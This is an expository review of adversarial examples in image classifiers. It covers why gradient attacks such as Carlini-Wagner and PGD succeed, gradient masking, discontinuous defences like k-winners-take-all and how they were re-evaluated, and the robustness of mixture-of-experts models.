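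A theorem about Gaussian noise makes the comparison with a plane more meaningful. Among all sets of errors with the same rate μ, a half-space, whose boundary is a plane, keeps the noisy copies as far from the errors as possible. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23, whatever shape the errors form and even if the classifier's scores jump. Ford and colleagues found that five networks came close to this limit, so their errors could hardly have been further from the noisy copies given their error rates in noise. A more irregular boundary would have brought the errors nearer. The theorem does not cover the clean picture at the centre of the noise, for which the evidence is the fit to the line.

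### Whether adversarial examples are dense like the rational numbers

According to the 2013 conjecture, adversarial examples are extremely improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers". This is false for any network with continuous scores, because the score gap is also continuous and so keeps its sign in some ball around any picture where it isn't zero. A correctly labelled picture with a positive gap therefore has a ball around it that contains no adversarial examples, and an adversarial example with a negative gap has a ball of mislabelled pictures around it. The only exceptions are exact ties, where the gap is zero and nearby pictures may have different labels.

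A limit on the slope sets a minimum size for these balls. If the score gap has a slope of at most 50 in the area, a gap of 10 at a point guarantees that every input within 0.2 of it is labelled correctly, and a gap of −1 guarantees that every input within 0.02 is mislabelled. Certified radii rest on the same reasoning.

This refutes the density claim but leaves most of the "extremely low probability" claim intact. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.02 has 10⁻³⁰⁷² times the volume of a ball of radius 0.2, so random sampling would never find it. A continuous function could have vast numbers of such pockets around every picture, but whether trained networks do has to be measured.

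Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture along the fast gradient sign direction, varied the size ε of the step, and recorded the network's output. The adversarial examples formed contiguous stretches of the line instead of scattered points, so an attacker needs a suitable direction and a large enough step, but the exact end point matters little. Ford and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices. In the slices they describe, an error found with random noise and one found with PGD belong to the same connected region, which looks roughly like a half-plane, though some of their other slices are more complicated. Neither experiment can exclude small pockets of error elsewhere, but the errors that attacks find do not seem to depend on them.

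Goodfellow and colleagues also argued from the fact that adversarial examples transfer between models. If adversarial examples occurred only at very precise locations, it would be odd for separately trained networks to make the same mistakes. They proposed that the networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and a shallow radial basis function network. When the shallow model was also wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis function network. The maxout network's mistakes are therefore partly those of a linear model, but the test compares only the chosen classes and does not measure how close to linearly the scores change between the original and adversarial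 inputs.

### Superposition

Two recent explanations start from what a network represents instead of how its loss bends. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) assume that a network represents each feature, such as a texture or a shape, as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store many more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly and few features are active at once. This is called *superposition*, and the overlap means that activating one feature slightly activates others.

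Suppose 80 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each contributes only 0.005 to the target, but together they contribute 0.4. This is the earlier dot-product argument applied to features instead of pixels. The network can suppress ordinary interference by adding a negative constant before the ReLU. With a constant of −0.3, the target stays at zero until the interference reaches 0.3 and then rises linearly, so an interference of 0.4 produces an output of 0.1. This explanation requires linear feature directions and at most a kink in the output, but no discontinuity.

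Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, though vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the two networks they compared in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

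On real networks, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, on ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But adversarial training might also discard fine detail and leave simpler activations, which would be easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped as much as before.

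This evidence has little bearing on curvature. The reconstruction error describes the activations for given pictures, not how the scores change between a picture and an adversarial example. In the small networks, the main attack added a little noise and then took a single gradient step. That step did a lot of damage, which is consistent with a nearly linear response over that distance, but a multi-step attack might have done more.

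### Regions that almost fill the space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the dimension of the region of pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that a region with enough dimensions comes close to every picture.

To sample the region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then calculate the *participation ratio*, the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances in the main directions, the ratio is

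(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it was above 135,000, and a string of gibberish gave much the same result as a real description. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more accurate under attack, and pictures lay further from these regions.

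The explanation doesn't depend on whether the scores jump or curve. If the scores are continuous, the region must have the full 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary geometric sense, because every picture in it is surrounded by a ball of pictures that also belong to the region. The region of pictures that people see as cats is also full-dimensional if they still see a cat after any sufficiently small change. So is the region for a linear classifier with two classes, which is everything beyond a plane where the score gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. The participation ratio is more informative than this dimension because it depends on how widely the samples spread in each direction, but a high value is compatible with a linear score function.

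The sampling method also makes the result harder to interpret. Random noise has a participation ratio close to the maximum. If a short walk from almost any noise picture reaches the region, the samples will still be mostly noise, so their ratio will be high. The high ratio is supposed to explain why the region is close to everything, but it would then be partly a result of that closeness.

Salvatore and colleagues support the link between dimension and distance with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from a few to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, so the distance falls from about 22 to about 7. That is still about 36 times the average distance of 0.195 in Weng and colleagues' attack, which started from photographs instead of random points and only had to change the label, without reaching 90% confidence.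 Even so, the ellipsoid's dimension explains only part of why the region is so close. The rest of the explanation must come from the region's shape and position, which depend on how the scores change around real pictures.

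## Why gradient attacks need a continuous objective

Most of the attacks described so far find adversarial examples by following a gradient, so their successes are evidence about how the scores change around a picture. The attacker never differentiates the label map itself, and the strength of the evidence depends on which function is differentiated instead.

### From a label to a loss

Szegedy and colleagues look for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network assign a chosen label l to the picture x + r, while keeping every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. An attacker can't find r by differentiating the function from pictures to labels, because its gradient is zero at almost every picture and doesn't exist at the boundaries between classes.

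They therefore replace the condition on the label with the network's loss, computed as if l were the correct label. They explicitly assume that this loss is continuous. The attack then minimises

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

over all r that keep the pixels in range. The first term penalises long perturbations, the second penalises labels other than l, and the constant c sets the balance between them. To find the minimum, they use L-BFGS, a standard method that follows gradients and estimates curvature from how they change between steps.

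Suppose a single number r ≥ 0 describes the perturbation, and the score for label l minus the score for the only other label is 2r − 1. The predicted label then changes to l at r = 0.5, and the loss is log(1 + e^(1 − 2r)).

- With c = 1.2, the minimum is at r = 0.30, which is too short to change the label.
- With c = 0.5, it is at r = 1.05, more than twice as far as necessary.
- With c = 1, it is at exactly 0.5.

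The attacker doesn't know the right c in advance, so the method includes a line search, repeating the optimisation with different values of c. The attacker wants the largest c that still produces the label l, because c multiplies the perturbation's length and larger values therefore penalise long perturbations more. The 2013 paper instead describes this as a search for the smallest c that produces l.

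Replacing the loss in the example with a penalty of 1 for the wrong label and 0 for the right one leaves the best perturbation practically unchanged. With c = 1, the total is 1 at r = 0 and about 0.5 just past r = 0.5. But the slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, and the jump itself has no gradient. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect the benefit of changing the label, and gradient descent shortens r until it is back at zero.

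### One step on two pixels

In a picture with two pixels, both equal to 0.5, let the score gap be 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.2. The gap is 0.3, which is positive, so the label is correct. The gradient is (3, −2), so an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 lowers the first and raises the second, as in the fast gradient sign method. From the gradient, the attacker predicts that the gap will fall by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, to −0.2. The table compares this prediction with the result for the same gap, for two modified versions of it, and for the label map.

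| Function | Value at (0.5, 0.5) | Gradient there | Predicted value at (0.4, 0.6) | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap | 0.3 | (3, −2) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The gap plus max(0, x₂ − 0.55), which has a kink | 0.3 | (3, −2) | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| The gap plus 1 wherever x₂ exceeds 0.55, which has a jump | 0.3 | (3, −2) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| The label map, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

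The kink changes the slope, so the error grows gradually as the attacker moves past it, and here the attack still succeeds. The jump adds its full height to the error at once, and the attack in that row fails, even though (0.4, 0.55) is an adversarial example with a gap of −0.1.

Along a straight line, the total change in a Lipschitz function is the integral of its slope. If an otherwise Lipschitz function has jumps, the total change also includes their heights, which the gradient doesn't capture. The label map changes only at jumps, so its gradient captures none of its change.

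Gradient attacks need slightly more than continuity. The Cantor function rises from 0 to 1 without a jump, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker could not increase its value by following gradients. This is possible because the function has no Lipschitz constant. Ordinary networks have one within the range of possible pixel values, so their slopes account for all of the change in their scores.

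### Choosing what to climb

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven functions that could replace the condition that the network gives the target label. Each was meant to be zero or negative when the condition holds and positive otherwise. The table shows results for four of them on MNIST digits with randomly chosen targets.

| Attack objective | Success rate | Average L2 distance of successes |
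|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest other probability minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
| Highest other score minus the target's score, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |

They judged the score difference the most effective. Cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used, also succeeded every time, but with perturbations about 25% longer.

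All four objectives are continuous functions of the pixels, so continuity can't explain why some work better. Carlini and Wagner argue that functions of the probabilities can be almost flat where the attack starts. For 1,000 test pictures in each of two datasets, they drew a straight line from the picture to its adversarial example and found that the target's score rose almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve. If the target trails a single rival by 14, raising its score by one unit adds only about a millionth to its probability, but near a tie the probability rises by about 0.25 per unit.

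For one objective based on probabilities, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. This version of the attack multiplies the objective, instead of the perturbation's length, by a constant c. A value of c large enough to start the attack is then about half a million times too large by the end, and the attack no longer keeps the perturbation short. With the score difference as the objective, one value of c can work throughout. The attack uses the smallest c that succeeds, found through 20 rounds of bisection.

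Flat spots can also come from the limits on pixel values. If the attack lets a pixel's variable rise to 1.3 but the network receives 1, a small change to the variable has no effect, so the gradient is zero and can't move the variable back into range. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w. Afterwards they round the picture to the 256 storable levels. If rounding weakens the attack, they search the nearby storable pictures by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed to repair it. Their L2 attack needed perturbations two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier methods.

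Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turn the problem around. They fix the largest perturbation allowed and look for the highest loss within that limit. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)),

where L is the loss for the correct label, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. (The method climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate.) On MNIST, they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a max norm of 0.3.

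The loss rose fairly consistently from random starting points and soon levelled off. For each of five pictures per dataset, Mądry and colleagues then started the attack from 100,000 random points. The final pictures were far apart, with perturbations nearly perpendicular to one another, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will find much higher losses, though they concede that isolated higher peaks may exist.

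### Why kinks usually do little harm

ReLU and max-pooling put kinks in the loss, where it has no gradient. By Rademacher's theorem, a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points without a gradient have zero total volume. For example, |x| lacks a derivative only at x = 0, and a number drawn at random between −1 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.

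A gradient attack needs more than a gradient that exists almost everywhere. The Cantor function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to move. A Lipschitz function also has a gradient almost everywhere, and integrating its slope along the line between two points gives the whole change in the function between them.

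Mądry and colleagues make a similar remark about kinks, but theirs concerns the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which adversarial training uses, rather than the pixels. For weights θ, let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause. Training has to lower φ, which is itself the result of an optimisation over δ. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss has a continuous gradient in θ and only one perturbation maximises it, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The trainer can therefore find the adversarial example, hold it fixed, and update the weights as usual.

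For example, let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The highest loss over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 2, the worst δ is 1, and both the loss at that δ and φ have a slope of 1 in θ. At θ = 0, every δ is equally bad, and the gradient at a worst δ no longer reliably shows how to lower φ. The gradient at δ = 1 suggests lowering θ, but |θ| rises in both directions. This contradicts the statement by Mądry and colleagues that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers φ.

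The theorem's assumptions do not hold for their networks, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They argue that the points where the gradient is discontinuous have zero volume, so "we will never encounter the problematic points", and that the training loss fell steadily in their experiments. *MMA Training* (2018) gives a more formal argument for ReLU networks, using a version of the theorem based on directional derivatives (slopes in a single direction), which exist even at kinks.

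Kinks can cause trouble for an optimiser even though they occupy zero volume, because it doesn't choose its points at random and the minimum may lie on a kink. Carlini and Wagner ran into this when they tried to minimise the max norm by gradient descent. The max norm depends only on the largest change to any one input value, so following its gradient shrinks that change but not one that is almost as large. The second then becomes the largest, and the search goes back and forth between them. They solved this by penalising every change above a threshold and gradually lowering the threshold.

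A step can also cross many kinks without landing on one. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) estimates the effect by replacing ReLU and max-pooling with smooth approximations when computing gradients. For a wide residual network trained on images of house numbers, the replacement changed the measured accuracy under a one-step attack by more than 10%.

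### What a successful attack shows

When a gradient attack succeeds, the slopes it followed predicted the change in the score well enough over the distance it moved. That would be very unlikely if the score had large jumps packed so closely that every step crossed many of them. But even jumps at every rational number would be harmless if they were small enough. If their heights along a line added up to 0.01, together they could change the score by at most 0.01 along that line.

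A successful gradient attack doesn't prove that the network is continuous. Suppose the target class's score has to rise by 1 to produce an adversarial example, half through a steady slope and half through ten jumps of 0.05. The gradient accounts for only half the rise, but it points in the right direction, so the attack succeeds. The correlation of 0.9 that Carlini and Wagner measured doesn't rule out jumps either, because a staircase of ten equal steps has a correlation of 0.995 with a straight line.

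An attacker can even use the gradient of a different function. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) run the network unchanged but compute gradients with a similar differentiable function in place of any part that has no useful gradient. This method reduced the accuracy of a defence by Buckman and colleagues to 0%. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes that defence as a non-differentiable discretisation of the input.

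In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothes, once normally and twice with adversarial training, using perturbations of max norm up to 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule then recorded each of 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly labelled pictures per network. With a limit of 0.1, the average loss rose at every early step and then levelled off. Most pictures fooled the ordinary network after the first step, which changes each pixel by at most 0.025, though some may already have fooled it at the random starting point.

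The gradual rise in average loss is consistent with a loss whose gradient is informative throughout the attack. But an average over 3,000 pictures would also rise gradually if each picture's loss jumped once, at a different step, so the curves don't show whether the loss on individual pictures rises steadily or suddenly.

Durgule's main conclusion is that neither the loss curve nor the steadiness of the gradient measures robustness. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves under attacks limited to 0.1, but their accuracies at that limit were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. With perturbations up to 0.2, one kept 8.4% accuracy and the other 68.2%, but the loss curves don't cover attacks of that size. The gradients are better evidence, because the average cosine between successive gradients at the first step was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, although the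 two were about equally robust at 0.1. However, these results come from one small architecture on one simple dataset.

### Continuous networks with useless gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when the scores are continuous and adversarial examples are close by. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes in defences: operations that give no gradient or a wrong one, randomness in the network or its input, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Only the first can involve a jump, and it doesn't always, because numerical errors can also make gradients wrong.

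Defensive distillation masked gradients without any jump in the score function. Papernot and colleagues, who invented it, reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

1. Train a network while dividing its scores by a large number T, such as 100, before the softmax.
2. Train a second network of the same shape on the first one's probabilities, again dividing by T.
3. Use the second network without the division.

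During training, the second network learns to produce scores about T times larger than usual, which offsets the division. When the division is removed, these large scores go straight into the softmax. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

Suppose the correct class's score exceeds its only rival's by 20. Its probability p is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is p − 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero. An attack that relies on the computed gradient then can't change the input, even though the loss is continuous and its true gradient isn't zero.

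The score difference doesn't go through the softmax, so it keeps its slope. With this objective, Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every picture they tried. Distillation did make the perturbations longer, raising the average L2 distance for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the scores by T again before the softmax also repaired the 2013 attack but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. In a shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they used the same rescaling, with two other small changes, to repair another earlier attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST pictures.

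Masking can also arise from training alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picked a label at random according to its own probabilities and was rewarded if the label was correct. For a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 56%, against 5% with ordinary training, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by two to three percentage points. The gradients had become smaller and their directions unstable. But adversarial examples made for an ordinary network still fooled the new one, so PGD had missed errors close to the original pictures. The two networks differed only in their weights, so the new training method cannot have introduced a discontinuity.

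Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking. One-step attacks may do better than attacks with many steps, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. An attack may also fail even when it is free to change the picture completely, although such an attack should always succeed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a network that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients.

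An attacker can also avoid using gradients. According to Athalye and colleagues, attacks that don't use the gradient often do better than gradient attacks on masked networks. Some attacks succeed using only the labels. One starts with a picture that the network already labels differently and repeatedly halves the line between it and the original to find where the label changes. Twenty halvings locate such a point to within a millionth of the line's length. The attacker then tries small random changes around that point to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves along the boundary towards the original picture, and repeats. This requires the boundary to be fairly regular, but the scores on either side of it could have many jumps.

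## Networks with real jumps

Nearly all the networks discussed so far have continuous scores and are still easy to fool, so adversarial examples do not require jumps. Jumps might still make a network more or less fragile, and researchers have tested this on two kinds of network. The first has jumps in every layer, which its inventors added to protect it from attack. The second is the mixture-of-experts model, a common design in current language models, which has jumps because it switches off some of its parts to save computation.

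### Keeping only the largest activations

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation that depends on a whole layer. It keeps the k largest numbers in the layer and sets the rest to zero. If several numbers tie for the last place, it keeps the one that comes first. The paper set k to a fixed share of each layer, such as 10% or 20%.

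Suppose a layer has three units with k = 2, and the next layer sums its outputs with weights 1, 2 and −2.

| Activations | After k-WTA | Sum with k-WTA | Sum with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2.01, 2.00 | 5, 2.01, 0 | 9.02 | 5.02 |
| 5, 2.00, 2.01 | 5, 0, 2.01 | 0.98 | 4.98 |

When two activations change by 0.01, the sum falls by about 8 with k-WTA but only by 0.04 with ReLU. If the two activations differed by only a millionth, swapping them would still change the k-WTA sum by about 8, so this is a true jump.

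ReLU also switches units on and off, but only at zero, where a unit contributes nothing. k-WTA swaps one unit for another when their values tie, so the output jumps by the tied value times the difference between their outgoing weights, here 2 × 4 = 8. Keeping fewer units makes the jumps larger because ties then occur at higher values. Between jumps, a k-WTA network is linear, just as a ReLU network is between kinks.

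Xiao and colleagues wanted the jumps to lie so close together that a gradient would be useless after a very short step. They prove a theorem about one layer with l units, m inputs, Gaussian random weights and no added constants. Making a picture brighter or darker as a whole doesn't change which units are largest, so only the sideways part of a change counts. Let γ be the share of units that stay active, and suppose the sideways change is at least √β times the length of the input. The set of active units then changes with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, provided that l is at least a constant times

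(m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ)).

Wider layers therefore have more closely spaced jumps. But for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 inputs, γ = 0.1 and a sideways change of a tenth of the picture's length, the formula gives a required width of about 46 million units if the constant is 1. The widest layers of the ResNet-18 that Xiao and colleagues trained have about 65,000 units.

Measurements are better evidence that the jumps are close together. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) measured the score gap of a trained k-WTA network while changing an image in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant, switched abruptly to another level, stayed there, and switched again, while the image changed by no more than 0.1%.

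Xiao and colleagues call these discontinuities "dense", but only in the sense that they are closely spaced. A finite network has finitely many possible sets of active units, and flat boundaries separate the regions of input space where different sets are active. The network therefore has no jumps within some small ball around any picture that isn't exactly on a boundary.

### Why training still works

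Training also follows gradients, so the jumps could interfere with it. Xiao and colleagues report that training converged slowly when 20% or fewer of the units were active. They avoided this by starting with a larger share of active units and lowering it gradually.

To explain why training succeeds, Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough random layer, two training pictures that point in different directions have no active units in common. Training could then adjust the weights for each picture separately. This can't be literally true when each picture activates 10% of the units, because at most ten pictures can then have entirely separate sets, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Xiao and colleagues concede that in practice the sets overlap somewhat.

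Their other reason is more convincing. The training loss is a sum over many pictures, and a small change to the weights pushes only a few of them across a jump, so the total changes almost smoothly. An attacker works on one picture at a time and doesn't benefit from this averaging.

### The claimed robustness and the re-evaluation

Xiao and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of max norm up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The fourth column below gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. The last column gives the accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues measured on the released k-WTA networks at the same limit.

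| Training | Activation | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, Xiao and colleagues | Under attack, Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, 10% active | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, 10% active | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The original attacks failed because a gradient describes only the small linear piece that contains the picture. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over many nearby points, which smooths out the jumps and gives the attack a usable direction.

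When a network's gradients are masked, adversarial examples made on another network may work better than a direct gradient attack. Xiao and colleagues looked for this common sign of masking and found the opposite, even when the other network was a separately trained copy of the same design. Tramèr and colleagues reply that such transferred examples are often weak unless the two networks are nearly identical, which separately trained copies are not. The weakness of the transferred examples was therefore poor evidence that the network was robust.

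### Hidden or removed

Tramèr and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that separates hiding adversarial examples from removing them. If we round an ordinary network's scores to, say, the nearest 0.001, the score function becomes a staircase whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a simple gradient attack fails. But rounding changes the gap between two scores by at most 0.001, so every adversarial example with a gap below −0.001 remains adversarial.

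Some defences put the jumps at the input instead, by discretising the pixels. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, and an attacker wants to raise a pixel by up to 0.03. The rounded value rises by 0.1 if the pixel is within 0.03 of the next switching point above it, and otherwise stays the same. For pixels spread evenly between switching points, the rise happens 30% of the time, so the average rise is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, the same as without rounding. If the scores are linear in the rounded pixels, rounding therefore does not reduce the attack's average effect on them.

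This fits with Athalye and colleagues' successful attack on a discretising defence. Xiao and colleagues knew of that attack but argued that k-WTA was different because an attacker would need a smooth substitute for every layer, and their errors would build up. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-WTA succeeded without smooth substitutes.

These cases suggest that the jumps made adversarial examples harder for gradient search to find but did not remove them. With ordinary training, the k-WTA and ReLU networks both had 0% accuracy under attack. With adversarial training, the k-WTA network did far worse than the 43.6% reported for ReLU. A stronger attack might have lowered the ReLU figure somewhat, but the gap would probably still be large.

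One explanation is that the jumps kept the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues also suspect that the jumps create new adversarial examples, because large fluctuations in the scores could change the label of a picture that a continuous network would classify confidently and correctly. The accuracy of 0.16% is consistent with either explanation, so it doesn't show that jumps by themselves make a network more fragile.

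### How top-k routing jumps

A *mixture-of-experts* layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score. With top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest scores process the input, and the layer averages their outputs using softmax weights. The model can then have many more parameters without much more computation per input.

Suppose there are two experts, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs −1. For an input number x, the router gives them scores of 1000x and −1000x. With k = 1, the layer outputs 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so it equals sign(x) except at x = 0, where the scores tie. With smooth routing, the layer always takes a weighted average of both experts, and its output is tanh(1000x). These are the discontinuous function and its steep, continuous approximation from the table in the first section.

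The jump is often smaller when k is larger. Suppose one expert leads by 2, and the experts that output 1 and −1 tie for second place. With k = 2, the second-place expert has a weight of about 0.12, so swapping the tied experts changes the output by 0.24 instead of 2. If the tied experts give the same output, there is no jump.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that top-k routing among experts with constant outputs can approximate any bounded continuous function as closely as desired, given enough experts. For example, 100 constant experts with k = 1 can approximate the function f(x) = x between 0 and 1 with a staircase whose steps are 0.01 high and which is never off by more than 0.005. A network with jumps can thus be practically indistinguishable from a continuous one. According to their bound, though, halving the error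 for a function of d inputs takes about 2ᵈ times as many experts, which may be impossible for pictures, where d is large.

The output also jumps when the router's weights change. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, handle this by counting the different selections of experts that a router can make on a given sample. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) uses a similar count. Both papers are about how much data a model needs, not about adversarial examples. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that activating fewer experts saves computation but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed in the worst case.

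### A slope bound for smooth routing

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, point out that sparse mixtures are not continuous, so they analyse smooth routing instead. Let expert i have output fᵢ, softmax weight pᵢ and Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, and let the router's score for it be sᵢ·x. The layer's output is the sum of the products pᵢfᵢ, so it can change because the experts' outputs change or because their weights do. The slope at x is at most

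(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …) + ‖p₁f₁(s₁ − s̄) + p₂f₂(s₂ − s̄) + …‖,

where s̄ is the average of the vectors sᵢ, weighted by pᵢ.

When one expert has nearly all the weight, the second part almost vanishes. When two experts tie at a weight of 1/2 each, it equals

¼ · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖.

In the example with outputs 1 and −1, the slope at the tie is ¼ × 2 × 2,000 = 1,000, the same as the slope of tanh(1000x) at zero. Multiplying the router's scores by ten makes this slope ten times larger, but the total change in output is still 2. Top-1 routing is the limit as the multiplier grows, and it has no Lipschitz constant unless the experts' outputs agree wherever their scores tie.

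Puigcerver and colleagues also show that specialised experts can be less steep than a single model. They consider linear experts, each assigned one group of data in advance. If the groups lie in perpendicular subspaces and the experts are equally steep, each of E experts has 1/√E times the slope of a single linear model fitted to all the data, or a quarter of the slope with 16 experts. The single model is less steep for other data. For example, if there are two groups and the second consists of the negatives of the first group's inputs, with the same targets, the single model has a slope of zero and the experts generally don't.

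*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that sparse mixtures can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than dense models, which have no routing. But the theorem compares the individual experts with a dense model and excludes the case where an input crosses from one expert to another, so it doesn't apply to the jump.

### How robust the mixtures are

Puigcerver and colleagues compared ViT-B/32, a dense image transformer, with V-MoE-B/32, a mixture-of-experts version that replaces every other feedforward layer with 32 experts and sends each image patch to two of them. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the dense model had an error rate of 19.3% and the mixture 17.8%. Under 40-step PGD attacks, the mixture kept a lower error over a wide range of perturbation sizes, both before and after they fine-tuned the two models on adversarial examples.

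The attacks changed the routing a great deal. Puigcerver and colleagues measured each patch's rate of change as one minus the fraction of experts selected both before and after the attack, out of all those selected at either time. If the experts were A and B before and A and C after, the rate is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. In one layer, the average rate reached almost 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD, a stronger version of the attack. If every changed patch swapped exactly one expert, these rates would mean that about 30% of patches changed under PGD and 75% under AutoPGD.

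Because the mixture kept its lead despite these changes, the researchers suggest that the experts on either side of a tie give similar outputs, which would make the jumps small. They infer this from the accuracy and did not measure the jumps. The comparison also has two weaknesses. First, the mixture needed about 40% more computation per picture than the base dense model (12.4 against 8.9 billion operations), and a larger dense model roughly matched its robustness with even more computation. Second, PGD and AutoPGD both follow gradients, and the k-WTA results show that gradient attacks can make a network with jumps look more robust than it is.

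Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, tested which part of a mixture is most fragile. Their model had four ResNet-18 experts and classified 92.14% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They used perturbations of up to 8/255. To target the experts, they held the routing weights fixed while searching for a perturbation. To target the router, they held the experts' inputs fixed. They then fed each altered picture to the whole model.

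| Target of the attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 52.54% | 14.25% |
| Experts | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Router | 54.67% | 55.2% |

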